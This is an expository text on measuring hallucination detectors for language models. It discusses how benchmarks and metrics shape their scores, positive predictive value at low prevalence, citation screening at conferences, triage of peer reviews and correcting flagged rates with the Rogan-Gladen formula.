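Belikova and Rykov write this dependence as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the result of detector d on benchmark B is

S(d; B) = the average over B of μ(Π(d(x, y, E)), ℓ)

The detector receives an input x, a model's answer y and any available evidence E. Π converts its output into the form that the benchmark grades, for example by applying a threshold or by combining the scores of several claims into one. The measure μ then compares the result with the label ℓ. The benchmark fixes μ and ℓ, as well as which answers go into the average, how their errors arose, which labels annotators could choose and what rule they followed. Changing any of these can change S even if the detector stays the same.

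Taken literally, the formula fits accuracy better than AUROC, because accuracy is an average over single answers and AUROC is an average over pairs. Both depend on the benchmark in the same way.

Some detectors mark the part of an answer that is wrong, and their scores depend heavily on the choice of measure. In an example from Belikova and Rykov, annotators label the same text by character, word, entity or sentence, and one unchanged prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on the annotation and the measure used with it.

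A detector's score can depend on how much text the annotator marked, even when both found the same error. Suppose a detector marks "1884" in "Noether was born in 1884". If the annotator marked the same four characters, the detector gets a perfect score on any measure. If the annotator marked "born in 1884", which has 12 characters, the detector scores 0 for exact boundaries, 4/12 (0.33) for shared characters divided by all characters either of them marked, and 2 × 4/(4 + 12) (0.50) for character F1.

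People disagree about boundaries in this way. Belikova and Rykov used 154 English answers, each marked by several annotators. They treated one person's marks as a prediction and scored them against everything the other annotators had marked. In 376 cases, the person's marks lay inside the broader marked areas and formed the same number of separate pieces. The table gives the scores for those cases on four measures, along with the scores for an artificial detector that marks a single character inside each error.

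| Measure | What earns credit | Narrower marks by a person | One character per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | Identical boundaries | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| Character overlap | Shared characters out of all marked | 0.503 | 0.031 |
| Character F1 | Shared characters, relative to the total length of both marks | 0.605 | 0.057 |
| Span Coverage F1 | A mark that lies inside an annotated area | 1.000 | 1.000 |

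A careful annotator, scored as a detector, would fail on the first measure and get a perfect score on the last. Belikova and Rykov proposed that last measure, Span Coverage F1, and they include the one-character test to show its weakness. A detector can get a perfect score while locating only about 3% of the wrong text, so they recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 alongside a measure that counts overlap.

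### Benchmarks that give the answer away

How a benchmark's errors were produced can affect a detector's score even more than the choice of measure. Some benchmarks collect mistakes that models made without being asked to, while others contain deliberately written errors, which may differ from sound answers in ways unrelated to truth. For *HaluEval* (2023), ChatGPT was instructed to write wrong answers, and a filter kept the harder ones. The paper warns that the quality of these answers depends on how well ChatGPT followed its instructions.

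*PARALLAX* tested how much such differences help detectors. It ran 22 methods on six datasets with the model Llama-3.3-70B. It also tested eleven other models, but with only a few of the methods and on two of the datasets. According to the paper, four of the six datasets place both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the model's prompt. As a control, the study measured how similar the two answers were in wording, using word counts that give more weight to rare words. This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval without using any information from inside the model.

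These are some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT is the paper's own probe, trained on how activations change between four of the model's upper layers. "Activation variance" is a classifier trained on how much the activations differ across ten replies.

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.98 | 0.69 | Not applicable | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
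| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The baseline uses the reference answer, which a detector in ordinary use would not have, so its 0.98 doesn't prove that DRIFT relied on wording. A second test is more convincing because DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when Llama wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions. Most of DRIFT's apparent skill had come from the prepared answers. Many other methods, including SAPLMA, stayed near chance on HaluEval even with the prepared answers, so the flaw in the dataset raised the scores of only some detectors.

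RAGTruth contains errors that models made themselves. *PARALLAX* states that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it and concludes that detecting these errors from activations remains unsolved. But the paper's results table shows a wider range. Of the 21 methods with a RAGTruth result, 19 scored between 0.46 and 0.57, while PRISM scored 0.39 and activation variance scored 0.78. The text does not discuss the 0.78, which would be the most interesting result in the study if it is right. Three tables also give different AUROCs for DRIFT on HaluEval (0.96, 0.91 and 0.64). Most methods probably do perform near chance on RAGTruth, but anyone citing a single figure should check which table it comes from.

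Some of the low scores may also reflect how the study rebuilt other people's detectors. It reimplemented SAPLMA, HaMI, PRISM and MIND, and its IRIS is its own version of an earlier idea. Its SAPLMA uses logistic regression instead of the small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell trained. A poor result for one of these methods is therefore weaker evidence against the original than a poor result for SelfCheckGPT, because the study used SelfCheckGPT's official code.

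### What the 0.91 on HaluBench measures

SAPLMA and DRIFT did well on HaluBench with all twelve models. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, and both averaged 0.88. *PARALLAX* counts this as detection of freely generated errors and says an automated judge supplied the labels.

*Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) introduced HaluBench, which has roughly 15,000 items. About 10,000 come from HaluEval and 900 from RAGTruth, with its human labels. The rest come from four question-answering datasets. Half of these keep the correct answer, and in the other half GPT-4o subtly changed the answer so that it contradicted the source. In one example, a football report mentions field goals of 42 yards by the Chiefs and 41 yards by the Rams, and the altered answer says that the Rams kicked the longest. Most of the labels therefore record how the answer was made. An annotation check on 200 of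 the items found 94% agreement with the labels.

The probes separated prepared wrong answers from right ones while Llama read them. This may be useful for checking text from another source, but it is weaker evidence that a probe would detect Llama's own mistakes as it writes. The text-similarity baseline reached 0.77 on HaluBench, so wording may account for part of the 0.91, though probably not all of it.

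Activation variance illustrates the formula for S well. It had an AUROC of 0.82 on HaluBench and 0.27 on TruthfulQA. An AUROC of 0.27 is far from chance. Sound answers usually got higher risk scores than wrong ones, and reversing the scores would give 0.73. *PARALLAX* attributes this to TruthfulQA's errors being popular myths, which the model repeats with little variation. This explanation is plausible and fits what other studies found about repeated errors. The result is still puzzling, because the method includes a classifier trained on labels, which should have learned that low variation was the warning sign on this dataset.

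### When a pooled score exceeds its parts

A dataset can also mislead even when its errors are real and carefully labelled. Dubanowska and colleagues examined ReDeEP, a detector that compares how much a model attends to the source text with how strongly its stored knowledge alters the answer. On RAGTruth outputs from LLaMA-2 7B, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.732 with all tasks pooled. This was higher than its AUROC on any single task, which was 0.636 for answers to questions, 0.577 for summaries and 0.395 for text written from structured data.

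The paper's precision and recall figures imply that the test set had 150 outputs for each task, of which 123 were hallucinated for structured data, 52 for questions and 51 for summaries. Pairing each of the 226 hallucinated outputs with each of the 224 sound ones gives 50,624 pairs, and in 73% of them the two outputs come from different tasks. A detector can order many of these cross-task pairs correctly just by giving higher scores to text from structured data. ReDeEP's figures imply that it orders about 55% of same-task pairs and about 80% of cross-task pairs correctly.

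On the same counts, the rule that flags all text written from structured data and nothing else does so well because it catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated outputs (54%) and leaves 197 of the 224 sound ones unflagged (88%). These two rates average 0.71, close to ReDeEP's pooled score.

Activations did carry some information about hallucination within each task. Logistic regression on LLaMA-2's activations had AUROCs of 0.69 for questions, 0.66 for structured data and 0.64 for summaries, higher than ReDeEP's on all three. These scores are modest, but differences between tasks cannot explain them, because each was measured within a single task.

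Dubanowska and colleagues propose that researchers define the kind of hallucination they want to detect, then compare their detector with a naive rule based on features of the training data and with a simple linear probe. Researchers should also train or tune the detector on one dataset and test it on another. They should check that it is logically consistent, so that if it accepts "Noether was born in 1882", it rejects "Noether was not born in 1882". They should also try to make it mark the incorrect part of the answer. Finally, Dubanowska and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each task whenever error rates differ between tasks. This takes almost no extra work and would have exposed the problem with ReDeEP at once.

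The naive rule is probably the most valuable of these controls because it shows how much of a score can be achieved without looking at the answers. For the 600 answers in Cherif's test, it gives the 0.91 calculated above.

### Tests on new data

The questions, model and errors in a detector's actual use usually differ from those in the study that introduced it. Detectors did badly when Dubanowska and colleagues tested them under such changes. Those moved between tasks within RAGTruth did nearly as badly as those moved to SQuAD. Logistic regression trained on one task scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on the others. The highest score for any detector across tasks was 0.65, for SAPLMA in one pairing.

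The drop on SQuAD may come from the change in labelling as well as the change in questions. People labelled RAGTruth by marking unsupported text, whereas a Llama model labelled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers. A detector that had learned the first labelling rule well would lose some points under the second. This difference in labelling cannot explain the poor results between tasks within RAGTruth, where the same annotators supplied the labels.

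Detectors that need no training can also score lower on a new dataset, because someone still has to choose their settings. Using LLaMA-3 8B, ReDeEP scored 0.62 on Dolly, another collection of answers based on source texts, when its settings were tuned on Dolly, but 0.50 when they were tuned on RAGTruth. The loss was smaller on RAGTruth, where the score fell from 0.75 to 0.72 when the settings were tuned on Dolly instead.

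Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets, and a poor choice of measure can hide this. Cherif chose thresholds on one dataset to maximise F1, which combines precision and recall, and applied them to another. Thresholds from Natural Questions gave an average F1 of 0.85 on TruthfulQA, which is high but below the 0.96 that flagging every answer would give, because 93% of the answers were hallucinated. On ARC-Challenge, where 2.5% were hallucinated, the same thresholds gave 0.06, about what flagging every answer would give.

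*PARALLAX* reports that DRIFT scored 0.307 on HaluBench when trained on RAGTruth, which is worse than guessing. It scored 0.725 when trained on HaluEval, but about two-thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval, so this was hardly a test on new data.

The evidence of transfer is stronger for a language model trained as a judge. Ravi and colleagues trained Lynx, a version of Llama-3-70B, on 2,400 examples from four datasets. Lynx reads a question, a source text and an answer, then explains its reasoning and passes or fails the answer. On FinanceBench, which asks about company accounts and was not among the training datasets, Lynx was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the original Llama model. Its training evidently carried over to a new subject.

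The table compares the two models' accuracy on all six parts of HaluBench.

| Dataset | How the wrong answers arose | In Lynx's training data? | Llama-3-70B | Lynx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | GPT-4o altered correct answers | Yes | 69.4% | 86.4% |
| CovidQA | GPT-4o altered correct answers | Yes | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| PubMedQA | GPT-4o altered correct answers | Yes | 82.6% | 90.4% |
| FinanceBench | GPT-4o altered correct answers | No | 72.7% | 81.4% |
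| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote wrong answers | No | 87.0% | 88.4% |
| RAGTruth | Models made their own errors | Yes | 83.8% | 80.2% |

Lynx's gains were more closely related to how the errors arose than to which datasets it was trained on. It improved by 8 to 17 points wherever GPT-4o had altered the correct answer, including on FinanceBench. It gained little on HaluEval and got worse on RAGTruth, even though its training data included RAGTruth examples. A smaller version of Lynx shows the same pattern, with gains of 14 to 21 points on the altered answers, 3 on HaluEval and none on RAGTruth. When Ravi and colleagues added 2,000 more RAGTruth examples to the training data, accuracy on RAGTruth rose to 85.8%. Lynx seems to have learned to spot a particular kind of error in any subject, and to have needed more training on natural errors.

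The RAGTruth figures also show why accuracy should be compared with a baseline. Only 160 of the 900 answers were hallucinated, so a detector that passed every answer would be right 82.2% of the time, more often than Lynx.

In a later test of the smaller Lynx model, *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) reports an accuracy of 97.7% on CovidQA, close to the 96.3% reported by Ravi and colleagues, but 64.8% on DROP, where they had reported 77.8%. A different prompt or test sample might explain the gap on DROP. GPT-4.1 also did much better on CovidQA (90.8%) than on DROP (67.0%), so DROP is probably the harder dataset. Its questions often require comparing or counting figures in a passage, as with the field goals, whereas a CovidQA answer may be a phrase that appears in the source.

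Some probes also transfer, at least between similar tasks. Those of Bhandari and colleagues transferred unevenly from one set of trivia questions to two others. Dubanowska and colleagues say that their results do not show general detection to be impossible, and that some methods may work across particular pairs of datasets or for a narrower kind of hallucination. A developer therefore learns more from testing a detector on a few hundred labelled answers from the intended use than from a more precise score on a public benchmark.

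### Why "detection quality" is the right name

All these measures describe how well a detector ranks or classifies labelled answers from a stated source. "Detection quality" is a suitable name for this, but "factual accuracy" is not, because a detector can rank answers well without establishing any of the facts in them, and the labels may be wrong or measure only faithfulness.

SAPLMA's AUROC of 0.91 on HaluBench with Llama-3.3-70B means that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer would score higher than a randomly chosen sound one about 91% of the time. It does not mean that SAPLMA is 91% accurate, since accuracy depends on a threshold, which AUROC does not specify. It also does not mean that SAPLMA catches 91% of false statements, which would be a claim about sensitivity.

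## What a flag says about one answer

When a detector flags an answer, the chance that the answer is hallucinated is the positive predictive value. Bayes' rule gives this value from the detector's sensitivity and specificity and the prevalence of hallucinations among similar answers.

### From sensitivity to positive predictive value

Let H stand for "the answer is hallucinated" and F for "the detector flags it". There are two ways to write the probability that both are true:

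P(H | F) × P(F) = P(F | H) × P(H)

Dividing both sides by P(F) gives Bayes' rule. P(H | F) is the positive predictive value, P(F | H) is the sensitivity and P(H) is the prevalence. Since every flag falls on either a hallucinated answer or a sound one, P(F) is the sum of two parts, and the rule becomes

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

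Take an invented detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and run it on two sets of 1,000 answers.

| | 30% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, flagged | 240 | 16 |
| Sound, flagged | 70 | 98 |
| Hallucinated, not flagged | 60 | 4 |
| Sound, not flagged | 630 | 882 |
| Share of flagged answers that are hallucinated | 240/310 = 77% | 16/114 = 14% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are hallucinated | 60/690 = 8.7% | 4/886 = 0.5% |

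The detector is the same in both columns. At 2% prevalence, about six flags in seven are false alarms, because there are 49 sound answers for every hallucinated one and the detector wrongly flags a tenth of them. A flag is still informative, since it raises the risk from 2% to 14%. The 0.5% risk in the last row is low mostly because prevalence is low. Without a detector, the risk would be only 2%.

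### Likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule is simpler in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 30% is 3 to 7, or about 0.43, and 2% is 1 to 49, or about 0.02. Then

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability for a hallucinated answer divided by its probability for a sound one. The invented detector's likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.10, or 8, for a flag and 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22, for no flag. At 30% prevalence, a flag raises the odds that an answer is hallucinated from 0.43 to 3.43, which is equivalent to the 77% probability in the table.

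A detector's result is evidence about an answer only if its likelihood ratio differs from 1. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the answer is hallucinated, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. If 2% of answers are hallucinated, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if its likelihood ratio exceeds 49.

A score carries more information than the flag made from it. Suppose the invented detector flags everything above 0.5, and its scores fall into four bands:

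| Score | Share of hallucinated answers | Share of sound answers | Likelihood ratio | Risk at 30% prevalence | Risk at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 40% | 1% | 40 | 94% | 45% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 40% | 9% | 4.4 | 66% | 8% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 15% | 30% | 0.5 | 18% | 1% |
| 0 to 0.1 | 5% | 60% | 0.08 | 3% | 0.2% |

The top two bands produce the same flag, but a score of 0.95 is about nine times as strong evidence as a score of 0.6. A calibrated score already accounts for how common errors were in the calibration set, so it will mislead on a set where errors are much rarer or much more common.

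Choosing the prevalence for one answer takes judgement, because the answer belongs to many sets. An answer giving Emmy Noether's birth year is a date, a short answer and a claim about a famous mathematician. A model may get 2% of famous mathematicians' birth years wrong and 30% of obscure mathematicians'. The sensible choice is the most similar set with a measured error rate.

The likelihood ratio also varies between sets. The reply "1884" scored 0.08, and the bottom row of the table would put its risk of error at 3% or less. That figure is an average over all kinds of error. If the detector compares replies, and the user has reason to suspect a mistake that the model repeats every time, a low score is almost no evidence against that mistake.

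Two detectors can be better than one, but their likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if their mistakes are independent, both among hallucinated answers and among sound ones. Two independent flags with ratios of 8 each would have a joint ratio of 64, which would raise a 2% risk of hallucination to 57%. Two scores computed from the same ten replies are far from independent, so the second flag may add very little information.

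### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Some developers set the threshold by conformal prediction, which has a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a developer wants to miss at most 10% of hallucinated answers. They collect 99 answers that people have labelled as hallucinated, score them, and set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. The detector then flags every answer that scores at or above it.

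The guarantee holds because a new hallucinated answer from the same source as the 99 is equally likely, ignoring ties, to take any of the 100 places when they are all ranked by score. The detector misses it only if it takes one of the lowest ten places, so the chance of a miss is 10%. With n labelled answers and a target miss rate of α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. The guarantee does not depend on how the detector works. Applying the same method to sound answers limits the false-positive rate instead.

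The 10% is an average. A different 99 answers would give a different threshold, whose true miss rate could easily be 7% or 13%. The rate can also differ between kinds of error. For example, 80% of hallucinations might be wrong dates and 20% invented quotations. If the detector misses 5% of the wrong dates and 30% of the invented quotations, its overall miss rate is 10%, but it protects someone reading a quotation much less than that figure suggests.

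The guarantee also doesn't give the probability that an unflagged answer is wrong. A program that assigned scores at random would satisfy it too. It would flag about 90% of all answers, whether correct or not, and the remaining answers would be just as likely to be wrong as before. Sinha's similarity method did even worse on HaluEval. It caught about 95% of the hallucinated answers, as intended, but every answer it left unflagged was hallucinated.

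The counting argument also requires new answers to resemble the labelled ones, so it fails if users start asking different questions or the developer updates the model. The guarantee covers only what the labels measure, so one built on faithfulness labels does not show whether the source was right.

### Screening citations at low prevalence

Conference organisers now face the low-prevalence case. Language models invent references, and some of these end up in submissions. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports that the company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Software that checks references is a hallucination detector applied to bibliography entries instead of answers.

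HALLMARK is a benchmark of 2,526 such entries. The 1,036 valid ones come mostly from papers at five machine-learning and computer-vision conferences between 2021 and 2023. The others cover 14 types of error, from an identifier that leads nowhere to a real title with one or two words changed. Most of these entries are real references that the researchers altered, and only 108 come from actual incidents.

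The main test used 1,119 entries and 13 independent checkers. Twelve were language models working from memory, and one program only tested whether the entry's DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, resolved. The false-positive rates ran from 0.043 to 0.702. These are six of the 13, with the likelihood ratio of a flag calculated from the two preceding columns:

| Checker | False entries flagged | Valid entries flagged | Likelihood ratio | PPV at 2% prevalence |
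|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 9.5 | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 5.9 | 10.7% |
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 5.1 | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 10.0% | 5.0 | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 2.0 | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 1.3 | 2.6% |

On the benchmark, where 54% of the entries are false, about 71% of GPT-5.1's flags are right. But if only 2% of entries were false, 24 of every 25 of its flags would be false alarms. DeepSeek-V3.2 catches more false entries than any other model in the table, but its flags are very weak evidence because it also flags most valid entries. At 2% prevalence, a flag is more likely right than wrong only if the checker flags false entries at more than 49 times the rate it flags valid ones, and no checker comes close.

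Even 2% may be too high, because GPTZero counted papers, and each paper has dozens of references. If each of the 53 papers had two fabricated references out of 50, the rate per reference would be about 0.04%, though GPTZero may have missed some. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the positive predictive value falls to 2.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 1.0% for GPT-5.1.

The ratios in the table can also change with the prompt and over time. Shortening the instructions cut GPT-5.1's false-positive rate from 58% to 21% on a sample of 150 entries. When the researchers changed the prompt, the ranking of the models changed much less than the rates. Claude Opus 4.7's rate was 7.2% in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, with the same model name, prompt and settings. A conference that needs to know how much work its flags will create should therefore measure the rate on its own references shortly before it starts checking.

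Checkers are much more likely to wrongly flag some valid references than others. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of valid papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which appeared after its training data ended. The benchmark also contains 35 real preprints from February 2026, and 15 of the 18 checkers examined flagged all 35. If a checker flags every new preprint, real or invented, its flag on a new preprint has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the preprint is invented.

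### What database lookups change

A model's memory cannot include last month's papers, so searching bibliographic databases should help. With up to five lookups per entry in CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv, GPT-5.1 caught 96.7% of the false entries, up from 83.7%. Its false-positive rate also rose, from 41.1% to 47.8%, so a flag was still only about twice as likely for a false entry as for a valid one.

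Kim, Brendel and Reizinger trace the false alarms to how the model used the results. It tended to flag an entry as soon as one database returned no match, and no database is complete. They tested this explanation by replacing the model's judgement with fixed rules, applied to the same three databases:

| Rule | False entries flagged | Valid entries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
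| Flag if fewer than half have a match | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if none has a match | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The strictest rule cuts false alarms by a factor of 15 but misses three-quarters of the false entries. Many of the missed entries cite a real title with the wrong authors or venue, so the title search succeeds. A checker has to compare these details as well as search for the paper. It also has to distinguish a failed request from a search that finds no record, because a database that is down or rejects the request looks the same as one that lacks the paper.

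A two-stage system did much better. The researchers' own program, bibtex-updater, compared each entry's details with several databases, settled 882 of the 1,119 entries and passed the 237 doubtful ones to a language model that could look things up. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, the system caught 99.0% of the false entries and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the valid ones. At 2% prevalence, that gives a positive predictive value of about 35%, or about 26% with the 5.8% false-positive rate from a second set of entries. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger treat these results as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the benchmark, but even at this upper bound most flags would be false alarms.

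Lookups don't always raise the false-alarm rate. GPT-5.1, with bibtex-updater as an optional tool, wrongly flagged 4.5% of the valid references in a set of 341 that ChatGPT had written on 42 topics, compared with 47.0% in the main test. The valid references in that set were journal articles that the databases cover well.

### What counts as a hallucinated reference

In four of the 14 error types, the citation refers to a real work but describes it wrongly, such as by naming the wrong conference. These types make up 139 of the 519 errors in the second set of entries. A copy-editor would want them flagged, but a chair looking for fabricated sources may not.

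Kim, Brendel and Reizinger rescored 20 set-ups under different definitions, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when flags match labels perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance. Under the broad definition, the two-stage combination scored highest, at 0.941, and bibtex-updater alone scored 0.738. When flags on real but misdescribed works counted as false positives, the combination fell to 0.668 and bibtex-updater scored highest, at 0.688. Sixteen of the 20 set-ups changed rank. When the four types of misdescribed work were left out of the test, the combination was ahead again, at 0.936 against 0.845.

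Conferences also define hallucinated references differently. The 2026 instructions for area chairs at ICML, another machine-learning conference, count a reference as hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with a similar title. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) also counted references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". A flag on a reference with a real paper's title but badly wrong details can therefore be correct under ICLR's definition and a false alarm under ICML's.

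### How ICLR handled its flags

*A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) describes how the conference screened references. It received 19,525 valid submissions. Software extracted the references and looked them up in several bibliographic databases and on the web. The organisers report a "significant false positive rate" but give no figure. One cause was that some authors had translated foreign titles into English, so the software could not find papers that did exist.

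Before the organisers rejected a paper over flagged references, area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, checked those references. The programme chairs then checked all of them again by hand, so at least three people looked at each affected paper. If the checks confirmed hallucinated references, the organisers rejected the paper without further review, and its authors could appeal. ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, followed a similar procedure in 2026 with papers it had already accepted. Its experts reviewed every flagged citation, and the conference withdrew acceptance from over 100 papers that cited non-existent literature.

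In both cases, people fact-checked the flagged references, and their findings decided the outcome. This is the right division of labour at these error rates. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger add that a flag shows only that a reference's details did not match the databases searched, not that the author invented anything. They advise against using their benchmark to justify automatic rejection or to screen authors for misconduct.

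### When triage is worthwhile

Triage means sorting answers so that people check only the suspect ones. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many checks it saves, how many errors it misses and how serious a missed error is. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) provide unusually good figures for this in *HalluPeer*, because they also know what the detectors missed.

Two experts read 1,161 real peer reviews from NeurIPS 2024 alongside the papers under review, without seeing any detector's output. They found that 20 reviews (a prevalence of 1.7%) contained a hallucination, such as a claim that the paper contradicts. Lin and colleagues then ran several detectors on the same reviews, including Qwen3-32B, an open model they had trained on reviews with planted errors, and Claude Opus 4.7, which they prompted without training.

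| | No detector | Trained Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews to check | 1,161 | 272 | 20 |
| Hallucinated reviews found | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | Not applicable | 252 | 3 |
| Positive predictive value | Not applicable | 7.4% | 85% |
| Checks per hallucinated review found | 58 | 13.6 | 1.2 |

More than nine in ten of Qwen's flags are wrong, yet checking only the flagged items cuts the reading by 77% without missing a known error. If each check takes half an hour, an editor saves about 444 hours. Using Claude instead saves another 126 hours but misses three known errors, so finding each of those errors with Qwen takes about 42 extra hours of checking. That might be worthwhile if a false claim could get a good paper rejected, but hardly for a rough audit of review quality.

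With only 20 hallucinated reviews, these sensitivities are uncertain. A detector that catches 86% of them in the long run would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time, so Qwen's perfect record does not show that it misses nothing. Claude's false-positive rate, 3 in 1,141, is less uncertain and gives its flags a likelihood ratio of about 320, far above anything in the citation test. The model could compare the review with the paper, whereas the citation checkers in the table mostly relied on memory.

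Qwen's positive predictive value was also low in a separate check. Lin and colleagues inspected 200 consecutive flags from their trained detector on a larger collection of reviews and confirmed 11 (5.5%). Some false alarms came from reviewers quoting an exaggerated claim in the paper under review. A version of Qwen trained on ICLR reviews had been right in 87% of its flags on a set of NeurIPS reviews, about half of which contained a planted error.

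Lin and colleagues suggest that a person or a stronger model could make the final decision on Qwen's 272 candidates. A person is the safer choice here because Claude has already checked these reviews and missed three of the hallucinated ones. It would probably miss the same three if asked the same question again.

By the same arithmetic, triage can be impractical. A conference with 10,000 submissions and 50 references in each has half a million references. At 2% prevalence, GPT-5.1 would flag about 210,000 of them. Checking those at two minutes each would take about 7,000 hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro would flag about 29,000, which a large committee could feasibly check, but it would miss more than half of the false entries. An author checking a paper before submission has only 50 references. GPT-5.1 might flag 21 of them, and the author can check those in under an hour or simply check all 50.

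### What people do with a flag

All of this assumes that the person who sees the flag then checks the answer. Experiments suggest that warnings and highlights can help, though the effect depends on what the warning contains and whether it is right.

Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, had 12 people answer quiz questions about fictional company documents. Each person saw a language model's answer, which sometimes contained planted errors, and could open the source documents. Without highlighting, they got 78.1% of the questions right. Highlighting suspect sentences in one colour raised this to 84.4%. Using separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences raised it to 87.5%, and adding a written explanation to 86.9%.

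The detector behind these highlights was far better than most. It flagged every sentence with a planted error, and about 85% of the sentences it flagged were correctly flagged. GPT-5 both wrote the material and checked it, which may have made the errors easier to find. The gain of 6 to 9 points therefore shows how much highlights can help when the detector is this accurate.

Kamei and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing the detector's labels on 10 of 20 further answers. Participants got 78.6% of the questions right on those ten and 90.0% on the others. The test was exploratory and always came last, and the two groups of answers contained different questions, so something other than the labels may explain some of the gap. But the result is consistent with the worry that a wrong highlight draws attention away from the real error.

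Participants ranked the version with explanations as the most useful, although they scored no better with it than with colours alone. They opened the source documents less often with it, about 9 times per 20 answers compared with 12, though the statistical evidence for this difference is weak. Some said the explanations let them answer immediately, so an explanation can apparently replace the check it was supposed to prompt.

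*Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025) reports an experiment that compared warnings tailored to the answer with a standard warning and no warning. On answers with what the paper classes as high-level hallucinations, participants were right 81% of the time with tailored warnings, 69% with the standard warning and 56% with none. On answers without hallucinations, accuracy was between 97% and 100% in all three groups, so the warnings did little harm. A permanent notice may be too general to help at all. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), published in a medical education journal, reports a negative result from a randomised trial of such notices.

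*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations written by the answering model made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Showing sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. Inconsistencies in an explanation also reduced reliance on incorrect answers, which is some reason to show users when a model's replies disagree.

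A flag that only raises doubt may not stop a reader from accepting a false answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study of 77 people who worked with a language model that gave plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too heavily often copied whole paragraphs, and they sometimes accepted a false statement even after hesitating over it. A flag is easier to check if it comes with the passage or database record behind it. For flagged citations, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger recommend showing which databases the software searched and what each returned, so that an author with a valid reference can clear the flag by supplying the right record.

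## What flags say about a model's hallucination rate

A developer who runs a detector on thousands of answers often wants to know what share of the model's answers are hallucinated. The share that the detector flags includes false alarms and leaves out missed hallucinations, so it matches the true share only if these two errors happen to be equal in number.

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 20% of a model's answers are hallucinated. Out of 1,000 answers, the detector flags 160 of the 200 hallucinated ones and 80 of the 800 sound ones, so the flagged share is 24%. The developer then improves the model until only 10% of its answers are hallucinated. Out of another 1,000 answers, the detector flags 80 hallucinated ones and 90 sound ones, so the flagged share is 17%. The flagged share has fallen by only 29%, although the hallucination rate has halved.

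Because of false alarms, this detector would flag 10% of the model's answers even if none were hallucinated. The flagged share is higher than the true hallucination rate until a third of the answers are hallucinated, the point where misses and false alarms cancel out. Above that rate, the flagged share is too low.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the detector's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Let r be the true hallucination rate and f the flagged share. Flags fall on hallucinated answers and on sound ones, so

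f = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

Collecting the terms in r gives

f = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × r + (1 − specificity)

and solving for r gives

r = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, the corrected rates are (0.24 + 0.90 − 1)/0.70 = 20% and (0.17 + 0.90 − 1)/0.70 = 10%. Each is the share that human labellers would have called hallucinated, under whatever rule they followed.

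The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags hallucinated and sound answers equally often. Dividing by J enlarges any error in the flagged share. With a J of 0.7, an error of one percentage point becomes 1.4 points, and with a J of 0.1 it becomes 10.

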